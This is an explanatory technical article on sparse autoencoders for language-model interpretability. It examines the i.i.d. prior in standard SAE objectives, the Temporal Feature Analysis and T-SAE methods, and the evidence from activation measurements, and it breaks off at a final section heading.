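# Priors in Time: temporal correlation in language model activations and the assumptions of sparse autoencoders

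## Sparse autoencoders and the question of word order

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break a language model's internal numbers into parts that a person can name. SAEs are popular in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Standard SAEs work on one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Priors in Time* that this design conflicts with the data, because what a language model computes at one word depends heavily on the words before it.

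### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and written x_t for the token at position t. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that this list has 768 numbers in Pythia-160m, a small open model, and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model that Lubana and colleagues also use. In this literature, "time" means position in the sequence.

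A mechanism called attention lets the model use activations from earlier positions when it computes the activation at a given position. So x_t depends on token t and the tokens before it, but not on later tokens.

An activation is a list of numbers, each the output of one artificial neuron. Interpreting these numbers one by one works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most researchers who use SAEs therefore look for directions. A list of 2,304 numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. On this view, called the linear representation hypothesis,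 an activation is a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts that apply at that point in the text.

Such a space has room for only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, provided that only a few are present at once. In an early demonstration, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, each a pattern of neuron activity.

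### How an SAE rewrites one activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset b and applies a simple nonlinear function σ. The result is the code:

z_t = σ(W x_t + b)

The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation, x̂_t = D z_t, usually with another offset added. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary vectors, and each entry of z_t is the weight on one of them. The dictionary has more vectors than the activation has entries, and most weights are zero. Bhalla and colleagues use a dictionary of about 16,000 vectors in their experiments, and each activation uses 20 of them on average.

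Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together. In the notation of Lubana and colleagues, without the offsets, the objective over T activations is:

minimise (1/T) Σ_t [ ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ R(z_t) ], where z_t = f(x_t)

The first term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty: R grows as the code uses more or larger weights, and λ sets how much that matters relative to accuracy. The condition at the end requires every code to be an output of the encoder f. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more vectors than the space has dimensions typically allows infinitely many exact ways to write the same activation, nearly all of which combine thousands of vectors. Sparsity favors the short descriptions, and the whole approach assumes that these are also the meaningful ones.

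Three variants matter for what follows, and they differ in how they keep the code short.

The ReLU SAE is the oldest. Its nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, and its penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty pushes all the weights towards zero, including those that ought to be large. The user also cannot set the number of active vectors directly and has to tune λ to get the desired number.

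Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the K largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the training loss is just the squared error. They found that this TopK SAE reconstructs activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and that the gap widens as the SAE grows.

A fixed K gives a comma as many vectors as a name with a long history in the text. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this by setting the total number of vectors for a whole batch of activations. Suppose K is 2 and a batch holds two activations. The encoder gives the values 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 for the first and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 0.4 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first activation gets three vectors and the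 second gets one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so an activation's code no longer depends on which others share its batch, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. BatchTopK improved reconstruction at the same average sparsity, but the paper did not directly test whether people find the resulting features easier to interpret.

### One token at a time

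In all three variants, the trained encoder takes a single activation as input, so shuffling the activations from a page of text doesn't change the code each one gets. Shuffling doesn't change the objective either, because it is a sum with one term per activation. BatchTopK does link activations during training, but only through the shared budget, and their order in the text has no effect.

Shuffling activations differs from shuffling words. Shuffling the words before the language model processes them would change the activations themselves, because attention would mix in a different preceding context. Each activation x_t that the SAE receives therefore already contains information from context. But the SAE cannot compare x_t with earlier activations, so it cannot distinguish the part of x_t carried over from earlier from the part that arrived with the current token.

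Lubana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence about Harry Potter. It begins "There stood a dark-haired boy", then mentions a Gryffindor scarf, round glasses, a scar and a wand, and gives his name only in the last two words. A reader who reaches "wand" still remembers the boy, his hair, the scarf and the scar. If a language model does something similar, its activations at "glasses", "scar" and "wand" will all represent much the same description, with a little added each time, so neighbouring activations will resemble one another. Later activations will also contain more information. The sentence is only an illustration, and they report no measurements on it; their evidence comes from ordinary text.

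Bhalla and colleagues argue that standard SAEs often capture this kind of lasting content poorly. Many features track a single token or a bit of surface grammar, with labels such as "Sentence endings or periods". They think language models probably do represent the subject of a passage, but the design of SAEs steers them away from finding it. They consider this more likely than the models holding little beyond surface patterns. Lubana and colleagues agree, and try to identify in statistical terms exactly which assumption is at fault.

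### Priors, independence and stationarity

A forecaster who moves to a new town might assume, before seeing any weather records, that it rains there on three days in ten. An assumption made before seeing the data is called a prior. The forecaster might also assume that the days are independent, meaning that knowing whether it rained today doesn't help predict whether it will rain tomorrow. If the three-in-ten chance applies to every day of the year, the days are also identically distributed. Statisticians abbreviate the combination to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

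Real weather violates both parts of the assumption. Rain comes in spells, so the days depend on one another. In many places winter is also wetter than summer, so the chance of rain changes over the year.

A process is stationary if its statistics, including how one moment relates to the next, are the same at every point in time. An i.i.d. process is always stationary, but a process can be stationary without being i.i.d. In a town without seasons, for example, each day's weather could depend on the day before, and the weather would still be stationary if wet spells were as frequent and as long in June as in December. Lubana and colleagues report that language model activations are not stationary, because the degree to which neighbouring activations resemble one another changes from the beginning of a text to the end.

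Enough data can outweigh a prior, so an SAE whose objective contains an i.i.d. prior can still produce similar codes for neighbouring tokens when their activations are similar. But the objective does not reward that similarity. If a code that changes abruptly between tokens reconstructs the activations slightly better than a steady one, training favours the abrupt code. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

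### Two lines of work in neuroscience

Any sparsity penalty can be read as a prior, a belief about which codes are likely before seeing the data. This idea comes from sparse coding, a theory of vision from which SAEs descend. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of small image elements such that any patch of a natural photograph would be the sum of a few of them. They found short, oriented edges and stripes, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to, although nothing in the method referred to the brain. In a second paper, in 1997, they expressed the approach in terms of probability. The squared error measures how badly a code explains the image, and the penalty measures how implausible the code was before seeing the image. Minimising the sum of the two finds the most probable code. Lubana and colleagues apply the same reading to SAEs to show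 that the prior in SAEs is i.i.d. across tokens.

Olshausen and Field could fairly safely assume that their samples were independent, because patches cut at random from different photographs have little to do with one another. Researchers kept this assumption when they applied the method to text, even though consecutive tokens of a story are closely related.

The other line of work starts from signals in which order matters. When a cat walks across a room, the light on any one receptor in an observer's eye changes from moment to moment, but the cat's presence stays constant for seconds. In 2002, Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski turned this observation into a method called slow feature analysis. It searches for functions of the input whose outputs y change as slowly as possible, by minimising the average of (dy/dt)², the squared rate of change. A constant output would satisfy this trivially,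 so the method requires each output to have a variance of one. It also requires different outputs to be uncorrelated, so that they do not all capture the same feature. Shuffling the frames of a film would remove the temporal structure that slow feature analysis depends on, but would make no difference to sparse coding.

Lubana and colleagues draw on a family of such methods, which divide a signal into a part that is predictable from recent history, which tends to change slowly, and a new part, which tends to change quickly. They adopt this division but do not run slow feature analysis on language models. They also see a precedent in neuroscience, where some researchers came to doubt that the brain computes with separate cells that each stand for one thing, and turned to methods designed around the structure of the behaviour they wanted to explain. Lubana and colleagues want interpretability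 researchers to make the same change. The precedent is a reason to try such methods on language models, but it is not evidence that they will work there.

### The claim, the versions and the names

*Priors in Time* argues that standard SAE objectives assume that codes at different positions are independent and follow the same distribution. Language model activations break that assumption because they correlate strongly with their context and spread over more directions as a text goes on. The paper concludes that standard SAEs therefore tend to miss slowly changing content, such as which event of a story is under way, and that a method that first accounts for what the context predicts can recover it.

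The first version of *Priors in Time*, for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, contained only part of this. Its subtitle was *A Generative View of Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Representations*. The abstract described the mismatch and reported that SAEs recover concepts and reconstruct activations less well as a sequence goes on. This version called for new designs but proposed none. The preprint of November 2025 added one, Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), and changed the subtitle to *Missing Inductive Biases for Language Model Interpretability*. An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning method favour some solutions over others. The paper then appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Its three joint first authors are Ekdeep Singh Lubana of Goodfire AI, the independent researcher Can Rager and Sai Sumedh Hindupur of Harvard. The paper lists sixteen authors, but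 the online record of the proceedings lists only thirteen.

For ICLR, Lubana and colleagues also renamed their method "Temporal SAE", but left the old name in a few figures. Bhalla and colleagues, a separate Harvard group with no authors in common, had already written of "Temporal SAEs" in *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability*, an earlier version of their work for the 2025 ICML conference. Their full paper came out as a preprint in the same month as Lubana and colleagues' paper and appeared at the same ICLR, so the 2026 proceedings contain two different methods called Temporal SAE.

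Both groups object to treating tokens as unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues' method, T-SAE, keeps an encoder that takes one token at a time and adds a training term that rewards similar codes on adjacent tokens. Lubana and colleagues' method, TFA, changes the encoder itself, which uses earlier activations to predict part of the current one. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, announced a public demonstration of TFA on its site in its *Fall Update*. The announcement used the method's original name, which is more ambiguous than TFA.

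## What the SAE objective assumes and what activations look like

Lubana and colleagues use a short derivation from Bayes' rule to argue that standard SAEs assume independent tokens (Proposition 4.1). In a second proposition, they connect this result to a specific kind of failure. They then measure how far the activations of two language models depart from the independence assumption.

### From penalty to prior

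Take the codes z_1, …, z_T for all the tokens of a text and the activations x_1, …, x_T that they should explain. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the codes once the activations are known:

P(z_1, …, z_T | x_1, …, x_T) ∝ P(x_1, …, x_T | z_1, …, z_T) · P(z_1, …, z_T)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well the codes account for the activations. The second is the prior. The codes that maximise their product are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Taking the negative logarithm turns the problem into minimising the sum of −log(likelihood) and −log(prior).

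The SAE objective also has two added terms for each token, ‖x_t − D z_t‖² and λR(z_t). If each activation equals D z_t plus independent Gaussian noise, the squared error is −log(likelihood), up to constants. The penalty is then −log(prior). Undoing the logarithm gives:

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σ_t R(z_t)) = Π_t exp(−λ R(z_t))

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior has one factor per token, which makes the codes independent across tokens under the prior. Every factor has the same R and λ, so the distribution is the same at every position and the prior is i.i.d. The requirement that each code come from the encoder is not part of the prior, because it involves the activations.

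For the ReLU SAE, each factor is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The weights within one code are also independent, so this prior rules out relations between concepts as well as between tokens. TopK replaces the penalty with a rule that exactly K weights are nonzero. Lubana and colleagues rewrite the rule as Σ_t (‖z_t‖₀ − K)² = 0, where ‖z_t‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights in the code. This is also a sum over tokens. The resulting prior allows only codes with exactly K nonzero weights and makes every set of K equally likely.

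BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per token across a batch. The proof treats this constraint as another sum over tokens and concludes that the counts are independent draws from a distribution with mean K. The counts are not strictly independent, because the tokens in a batch share a budget, but the dependence weakens as the batch grows, so the i.i.d. description remains a good approximation.

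A corollary concerns sparsity. If the codes are i.i.d., so is anything computed from them, including the number of active vectors:

P(‖z_1‖₀, …, ‖z_T‖₀) = Π_t P(‖z_t‖₀)

Lubana and colleagues take this to mean that SAEs assume a roughly constant number of concepts throughout a text. TopK SAEs do use the same number of vectors for every token, but BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average, so one that averages 20 vectors per token could use 10 for early tokens and 30 for late ones if that lowered the error.

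### Independent prior, correlated codes

The derivation is a sound reading of the objective, but it also implies a claim about the data that could be false. Under the SAE's model, independent codes would produce independent activations, so strong correlation between activations would contradict the prior.

It doesn't follow that a trained SAE produces independent codes, since similar activations can still get similar codes.

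The derivation also applies beyond SAEs, since any loss that adds up separate terms for separate examples gives a product prior by the same steps. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, has a probabilistic version with this kind of prior. Yet PCA is a linear map, so activations that are close together stay close together in its output. TFA also keeps an i.i.d. prior for the novel part of each activation. If standard SAEs lose the continuity of a text, something besides the prior must make their codes change abruptly while the activations change smoothly.

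### Support switching

The preprint of *Priors in Time* gives such a mechanism in Proposition 4.2. The proposition assumes that activations lie on a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface of any dimension. At a point x on the surface, m(x) is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it. The support of a code is the set of dictionary vectors that have nonzero weights in it. If the sparsity budget K is too small compared with m(x), and the SAE still reconstructs accurately, then some neighbourhood of x contains two points whose codes have different supports.

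With a budget of K = 1, an SAE reconstructs each activation as a multiple of one dictionary vector, so all the reconstructions that use the same vector lie on one line. A line cannot cover a two-dimensional patch of surface, so an SAE with low error must switch to other vectors for points on the patch that are far from the line. Two activations on either side of a switch have codes with no vector in common. The general proof uses the same argument, since a fixed set of K vectors can only reconstruct points in a K-dimensional flat region, which cannot cover a patch with more than K dimensions.

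The main text states the proposition for K ≤ m(x), but the appendix proves it only for K < m(x). The difference matters because an SAE with K = 2 can reconstruct all of a two-dimensional patch without switching if the patch lies in the plane spanned by two dictionary vectors.

The proposition also does not specify how large the neighbourhood is. A real SAE always makes some error, and one set of vectors is enough for a patch smaller than that error. The proof therefore cannot determine whether two neighbouring tokens fall on the same side of a switch, because that depends on how far apart their activations are and how accurate the SAE is.

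Proposition 4.2 involves neither time nor the i.i.d. prior. It would apply equally to an SAE trained on unrelated photographs, and to one with a perfect temporal prior but too small a sparsity budget. Lubana and colleagues connect it to time through the empirical claim that activations occupy more dimensions as context builds up, until the number of dimensions exceeds a budget that does not depend on position.

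They also connect it to feature splitting, in which a single concept is divided among several narrower dictionary vectors. In their example, Bob describes his week from Monday to Sunday. The activations for the seven days may form one connected shape, but if the SAE's budget is too small, its objective favors cutting the shape into regions and giving each its own vectors. They say only that feature splitting "arguably" shows this effect. That caution is justified, because researchers usually see splitting when they enlarge the dictionary, and Proposition 4.2 doesn't involve dictionary size. In the ICLR version, Lubana and colleagues leave out the proposition, which was the geometric step in the argument, and go straight from the corollary to feature splitting.

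### Curved concepts in real models

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) later examined the geometric step on its own. Its lead author, Usha Bhalla, also worked on T-SAE, and Lubana and Rager are among the co-authors. The paper agrees that many concepts form curved surfaces in activation space, but it is less critical of SAEs. It argues that the mismatch "does not by itself reject SAEs", because an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its codes. The geometry may still be scattered over so many vectors that nobody can read it from any one of them.

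They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of dictionary vectors covers the whole surface. In shattering, an extreme form of support switching, separate vectors cover separate regions with almost no overlap. In dilution, many redundant vectors overlap and no small group covers the whole surface.

To see when each occurs, they built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space, and trained TopK SAEs on it with a range of budgets K. Capture worked best near K = 4. Smaller budgets shattered the shapes, as expected from Proposition 4.2, and larger budgets diluted them. Raising K therefore removes the proposition's condition but doesn't guarantee a readable result.

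Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE, with budgets of 64, 128 and 256, on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They looked at surfaces for concepts such as colours, temperatures, years and days of the week, and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a surface took far more vectors than the number of dimensions it occupies. In most of the SAEs, some of the vectors for the year surface respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, while others carry information about the decade.

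A cycle of weekdays needs only a few dimensions, so a budget of 64 is large enough for that surface by itself. But the budget must also cover everything else in the activation, so it could still be too small overall. The experiment varied one concept at a time within fixed templates and did not follow activations through a text, so it is relevant to the geometry in Proposition 4.2 but not to the claim about time.

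### Measurements on ordinary text

Lubana and colleagues measured activations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile, a large public collection. They asked whether activations spread over more directions later in a text, whether the similarity between neighbouring activations depends on position, and how much of an activation its context can account for.

For the spread, they first tried established estimates of dimension, but found them too expensive to compute or prone to level off. They settled on effective rank. Take the activations at position t in M different texts, scale each to length one, and put their cosine similarities in an M × M table G_t. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Then:

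effective rank at t = (M² − M) / (‖G_t‖² − M)

Here ‖G_t‖² is the sum of the squared entries of G_t. The M diagonal entries are each activation's similarity to itself, which is 1, so subtracting M removes them. The result is one divided by the average squared similarity between activations from different texts. It is close to k if the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of them point the same way.

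Effective rank rose steadily with position in both models. For comparison, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations within each text after the language model had computed them. This gave every position a similar random mixture of early and late activations, so effective rank was necessarily almost flat. The comparison shows that the rise depends on position and is not an artifact of the formula. This is good evidence against the "identically distributed" half of the i.i.d. prior.

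Priors in Time computes the cosine similarity between the activation at position t and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. It compares these values with a surrogate that replaces each similarity with the mean over all pairs of tokens the same distance apart, which keeps the effect of distance and removes the effect of position. The real values vary noticeably with position, so the activations are not stationary in this respect either. A high cosine similarity doesn't by itself show that two tokens share a topic, because it also reflects whatever all activations have in common.

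The most striking number comes from the third measurement. Lubana and colleagues took the w activations before position t and asked how closely some weighted sum of them could match x_t. Geometrically, this projects x_t onto the space that the earlier activations span. If c_t is the projection, the share of variance explained is:

Σ_d var(c_t,d) / Σ_d var(x_t,d)

The sums run over the entries d of the activation, and the variances are computed across texts after subtracting the mean. With a context of 500 tokens, the share was as high as 80%.

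Even 500 random directions capture on average about 22% (500/2,304) of a vector's squared length in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, and about 12% in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space. Lubana and colleagues therefore include a random-direction baseline, and 80% is far above it.

The 22% baseline is easy to beat, though, because activations do not fill their space evenly. Even 500 activations from an unrelated text would probably explain much more than 22%, so measuring what this particular context contributes would require comparing it with such a text. The projection is also not a forecast, because its weights are calculated using x_t itself. If 2,304 earlier activations spanned Gemma's whole space, they would explain 100% of any vector in it. The 80% figure therefore shows that an activation lies largely within the space its context spans, which is a weaker claim than that 80% of it is predictable.

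### Effective rank and the number of concepts

Lubana and colleagues rely heavily on the rise in effective rank. They infer from it that later activations contain more information and need more concepts to explain them, which would conflict with the corollary's constant sparsity. But effective rank is measured across many texts at one position, while the corollary is about the number of dictionary vectors in a single code.

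The effective rank of activations across texts doesn't determine how many dictionary vectors are needed to represent each one. For example, suppose each activation at some position is exactly one of 100 orthogonal directions, all equally common. Two texts share a direction one time in a hundred, so the average squared similarity is 1/100 and the effective rank is 100, but one dictionary vector is enough to represent each activation. If every text instead had the same mixture of 50 vectors in the same proportions, the effective rank would be 1, but representing each activation would take all 50 vectors.

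Effective rank can also grow while the count stays fixed. Suppose each activation is the sum of two vectors, one shared by all texts and one specific to its own text, and all these vectors are orthogonal. When the shared vector makes up half of the squared length, the similarity between two texts is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the effective rank is 4. If the shared portion falls to a tenth later in the texts, the similarity drops to 0.1 and the effective rank rises to 100, though each activation is still a sum of two vectors. Something like this could happen in real text if documents have similar openings and then diverge.

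Proposition 4.2 depends on another quantity, m(x), which is the number of directions in which activations can vary around a single point x. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions can have an effective rank near 100, but m(x) is 1 at every point on it because the only way to move is along the curve.

It is quite plausible that the number of concepts per activation grows over a text, just as a reader remembers more of a story as it unfolds, but the rise in effective rank does not measure that number. A more direct test would fix K and check whether reconstruction gets worse at later positions. Lubana and colleagues reported such a decline in the workshop version of their paper. This is better evidence for their interpretation than effective rank, although later activations could also be harder to reconstruct for other reasons, such as rarer content that the dictionary covers poorly.

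### How long single features last

Another limitation of measuring whole activations is that two texts can show the same correlation over time even though different features produce it, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) point out in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They therefore followed individual SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. They used two standard SAE designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which has nested dictionaries of increasing size), neither of which has a temporal prior.

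For feature j, let p_j be the length of the activation along the feature's dictionary vector. After the feature becomes active at token t, its persistence τ tokens later is:

R_j(τ) = (average p_j at t + τ − overall average) / (average p_j at t − overall average)

The averages at t and t + τ include only cases where the feature was active at t. A value of 1 means the whole rise remains τ tokens later, and 0 means none of it does. Luo and colleagues compared real documents with artificial ones assembled from sentences of different documents. The artificial documents keep the word order within each sentence but have no continuing subject. Persistence faded more slowly in the real documents, so some of it comes from the document as a whole, which the random-direction baseline could not establish.

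This quantity describes the activation, but an SAE's code may still not capture what persists there. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested the codes by adding a weighted copy of an earlier token's code to the SAE's reconstruction at the current token, with one fitted weight for each dictionary vector. On held-out text, this reduced the reconstruction error, though by less as the distance between the tokens grew. Earlier codes from shuffled documents gave no such benefit. At a distance of one token, most of the fitted weights were positive, so the SAE had tended to give too little weight to directions that were active at the previous token.

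The result supports the central criticism in *Priors in Time* without relying on effective rank, since standard SAEs leave out some of the lasting content that their own earlier codes could have supplied. It also limits that criticism, because standard dictionaries already contain directions along which lasting content appears, so at least part of the loss comes from how the encoder assigns weights at each token. Persistence also varied greatly across features.

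## Temporal Feature Analysis and rival designs

To keep the lasting content that standard SAEs lose, TFA lets its encoder use earlier tokens. Rival designs change the training loss, give each feature a memory, or encode several tokens together.

### How TFA splits an activation

Lubana and colleagues model each activation as the sum of a predictable part and a novel part, both written in the same dictionary:

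x_t = D z_p,t + D z_n,t

TFA computes the predictable code, z_p,t, before the novel code, z_n,t. It first encodes the current activation and all earlier ones with a linear map and a ReLU. An attention layer then compares the current encoding, called the query, with each earlier encoding and gives the earlier ones non-negative weights that add up to 1. Further learned linear maps turn the weighted average of the earlier encodings into a direction in activation space that summarises the relevant context. TFA scales this direction to fit x_t as closely as possible. The result is the predictable part, D z_p,t, which is the projection of x_t onto the context direction.

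TFA then subtracts the predictable part and encodes what is left:

z_n,t = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − D z_p,t))

The function σ is the TopK or BatchTopK rule, so the novel code is sparse in the usual way.

A simplified example leaves out the encoding and the dictionary. Suppose the two earlier activations are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0), and the attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted average is:

0.6 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 · (1, 0.5, 0) = (1, 0.2, 0)

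If the current activation is (1, 0.2, 0.9), this average needs no rescaling, so it is the predictable part. The remainder, (0, 0, 0.9), goes to the sparse encoder, which can represent it with one dictionary vector along the third axis. A standard SAE would also have to use some of its limited number of active vectors to represent the first two entries.

The predictable part is the part of x_t that can be expressed in terms of the context once x_t is known, because x_t supplies the query and also sets the final scale. It is therefore not a forecast, and neither is the projection onto 500 tokens of context. If x_t had been (1, 0.4, 0.9), the attention weights could have been 0.2 and 0.8, and the same two earlier activations would have given a predictable part of (1, 0.4, 0).

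Training minimises the error of the two parts together:

minimise (1/T) Σ_t [ ‖x_t − D(z_p,t + z_n,t)‖² + λ R(z_n,t) ]

The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code, so the i.i.d. prior covers only that code and the predictable codes can correlate over time. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel codes need not be independent either. For example, a rare name split into several tokens might produce several surprises in a row. The objective does not reward the predictable code for changing slowly. If it does change slowly, it is because neighbouring tokens share nearly the same past.

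### Training and reconstruction

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three standard SAEs on 1 billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using text from the Pile. They trained the standard SAEs from scratch because ready-made ones gave inconsistent results. They also trained a version of TFA without the novel part, to measure how well the attention layer performs alone. The table gives the normalised squared error, where lower is better, with the share of variance explained in brackets.

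| Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Attention part alone | TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.20 (0.60) | 0.155 (0.71) | 0.152 (0.72) | 0.34 (0.29) | 0.139 (0.73) |
| Web text | 0.19 (0.69) | 0.144 (0.78) | 0.139 (0.79) | 0.36 (0.40) | 0.139 (0.79) |
| Code | 0.20 (0.65) | 0.154 (0.75) | 0.149 (0.75) | 0.38 (0.33) | 0.152 (0.75) |

TFA reconstructs activations better than BatchTopK on stories, equally well on web text and slightly worse on code. Lubana and colleagues present this as a check that TFA reconstructs about as well as standard SAEs, and the results support that limited claim.

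The attention part performs poorly on its own, so using the current activation as its query doesn't let it copy that activation. Its codes still form blocks that follow a story's events, though less cleanly than in the full method. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the attention layer's expressive power does not by itself explain TFA's results.

### Most of the length, little of the variance

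In the full method, the predictable part makes up 74 to 80% of the norm (length) of the reconstruction but explains only 11 to 17% of the variance. The novel part explains 64 to 66%. These figures are compatible because a constant component adds to length but not to variance. If activations alternate between (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, the constant vector (10, 0) accounts for 99% of their squared length and none of their variance.

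Lubana and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a slow signal dominates the average size of an activation, while a fast signal dominates its changes. But some of the predictable part may be an offset common to all tokens rather than slow context. Almost any average of earlier activations would reproduce that offset, even one taken from an unrelated text. On stories, TFA's remaining error is 0.139 by the normalised measure and 0.27 as a share of variance. If the first figure is relative to squared length and the errors average out to about zero, variance is roughly half of the squared length (0.139/0.27 ≈ 0.51), and the offset is the rest. The same calculation puts variance at between 0.6 and 0.7 of the squared length on web text and code.

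*Priors in Time* also says that the predictable part's share of about 80% agrees with the 80% found by projecting activations onto earlier ones. But the projection's 80% is a share of variance, and TFA's predictable part accounts for 11 to 17% of variance. A large gap is unsurprising, since the projection could fit 500 free weights to each activation.

The novel part alone has a normalised error of about 4, whereas an output of zero would score 1. This is hard to reconcile with the equations. If the two parts were perpendicular and added up to the activation, as the equations imply, leaving one out could not give an error much above 1. Either the parts don't fully meet these conditions or the scores use different scalings.

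### Is the comparison fair?

A standard SAE has to describe the whole activation with K dictionary vectors. TFA has the same kind of limit for the novel part, but it also has a predictable code with no limit on its nonzero weights, which typically number in the thousands. This extra capacity makes it less impressive that TFA matches BatchTopK's error.

Lubana and colleagues reply that counting nonzero weights overstates the size of the predictable code. Its effective rank is about 20 to 30, against roughly 400 for the novel code, so its many weights vary together along a few directions. They also narrowed the matrices inside the attention layer, which forces the rank down, and found that reconstruction quality was similar.

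The two codes also use mostly different dictionary vectors, although nothing in training requires this. About 2,000 vectors mainly serve the predictable code and about 8,000 the novel one, with an overlap of around 10%. In preliminary runs, giving each code its own dictionary produced similar effective ranks and a slightly lower loss.

The low effective rank reasonably answers the worry that the predictable code can store anything. It is less helpful for interpreting a code, because it describes a whole collection of codes. Each predictable code still mixes a great many dictionary vectors, so there is no short list of concepts to inspect. Averaging alone should also lower the rank somewhat, since averages over the same earlier activations vary less than the activations do.

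The comparison would be fairer with two controls, a standard SAE with 20 or 30 more active vectors per token and an SAE with an added dense, low-rank part that sees only the current token. If the second control matched TFA's reconstruction score, that score would reflect the dense part and not the use of context.

### An unstable division of labour

The objective rewards an accurate total, regardless of which part supplies it. Lubana and colleagues found that the two parts compete during training. The novel part dominates at first because reconstructing an activation is easier than assembling it from earlier ones. As the dictionary improves, the predictable part catches up, and after a chaotic period it takes over in successful runs.

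In unsuccessful runs, the novel part suddenly takes over again and makes the predictable part useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama-3.1-8B when the novel encoder used TopK. Switching to BatchTopK made the Llama runs stable. A different loss might remove the competition between the two parts. Lubana and colleagues suggest one modelled on the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity by predicting it and then correcting the prediction. One term would train the predictable part to reconstruct the activation by itself, and another would train the novel part on the remainder.

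If training runs with similar total error can divide an activation differently, then what counts as "novel" depends partly on the particular run, which matters for interpretation as well as for training. Repeating the training from several random starts would show how much the division varies.

TFA's results also depend on depth. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part did not come to dominate. Lubana and colleagues regard this as informative rather than a failure. They suggest that late layers, which have to produce the next token, may discard context they no longer need, so standard SAEs may have the right assumptions for those layers. They did not test this explanation, and the unstable training could also be the cause. They describe TFA as a lightly tuned first example and expect better variants.

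### T-SAE: similar codes for neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues keep the one-token encoder and account for time in the loss. Their T-SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level content, such as subject matter, and 80% for local detail. Training optimizes the high-level features to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the full set to reconstruct it more accurately. This part of the design comes from the Matryoshka SAE.

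The new ingredient is a contrastive loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. Training uses pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts. If h_t is the high-level code at token t and s is cosine similarity, the loss for one pair is:

−log [ exp s(h_t, h_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(h_t, h_{t−1}^j) ]

The sum runs over the previous-token codes of all pairs in the batch, including the matching one. A second term does the same with the roles of the two tokens swapped.

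In a batch of two pairs, if each code is identical to its neighbour's and unrelated to the other text's, the loss is −log(e/(e + 1)), or about 0.31. If all the codes are identical, it is −log(1/2), or about 0.69. The loss therefore discourages a constant code, which would be trivially smooth. Slow feature analysis also prevents this by requiring its outputs to vary.

The T-SAE's contrastive term links codes at different positions, so its objective no longer splits into one term per token and its prior is not i.i.d. This addresses the criticism of standard SAEs more directly than TFA does, but the T-SAE's encoder still can't use earlier activations.

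Bhalla and colleagues compared T-SAE with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but not with TFA. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, T-SAE's high-level codes clustered by subject and by question, while its low-level codes clustered by part of speech. The Matryoshka codes clustered mostly by part of speech.

Luo and colleagues later trained their own T-SAEs and found that features in the high-level group did not clearly persist longer than those in the low-level group. On Pythia-160M, the high-level codes changed more abruptly than the low-level codes, but on Gemma-2-2B they were smoother, as intended.

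### Averaging over a turn and encoding across positions

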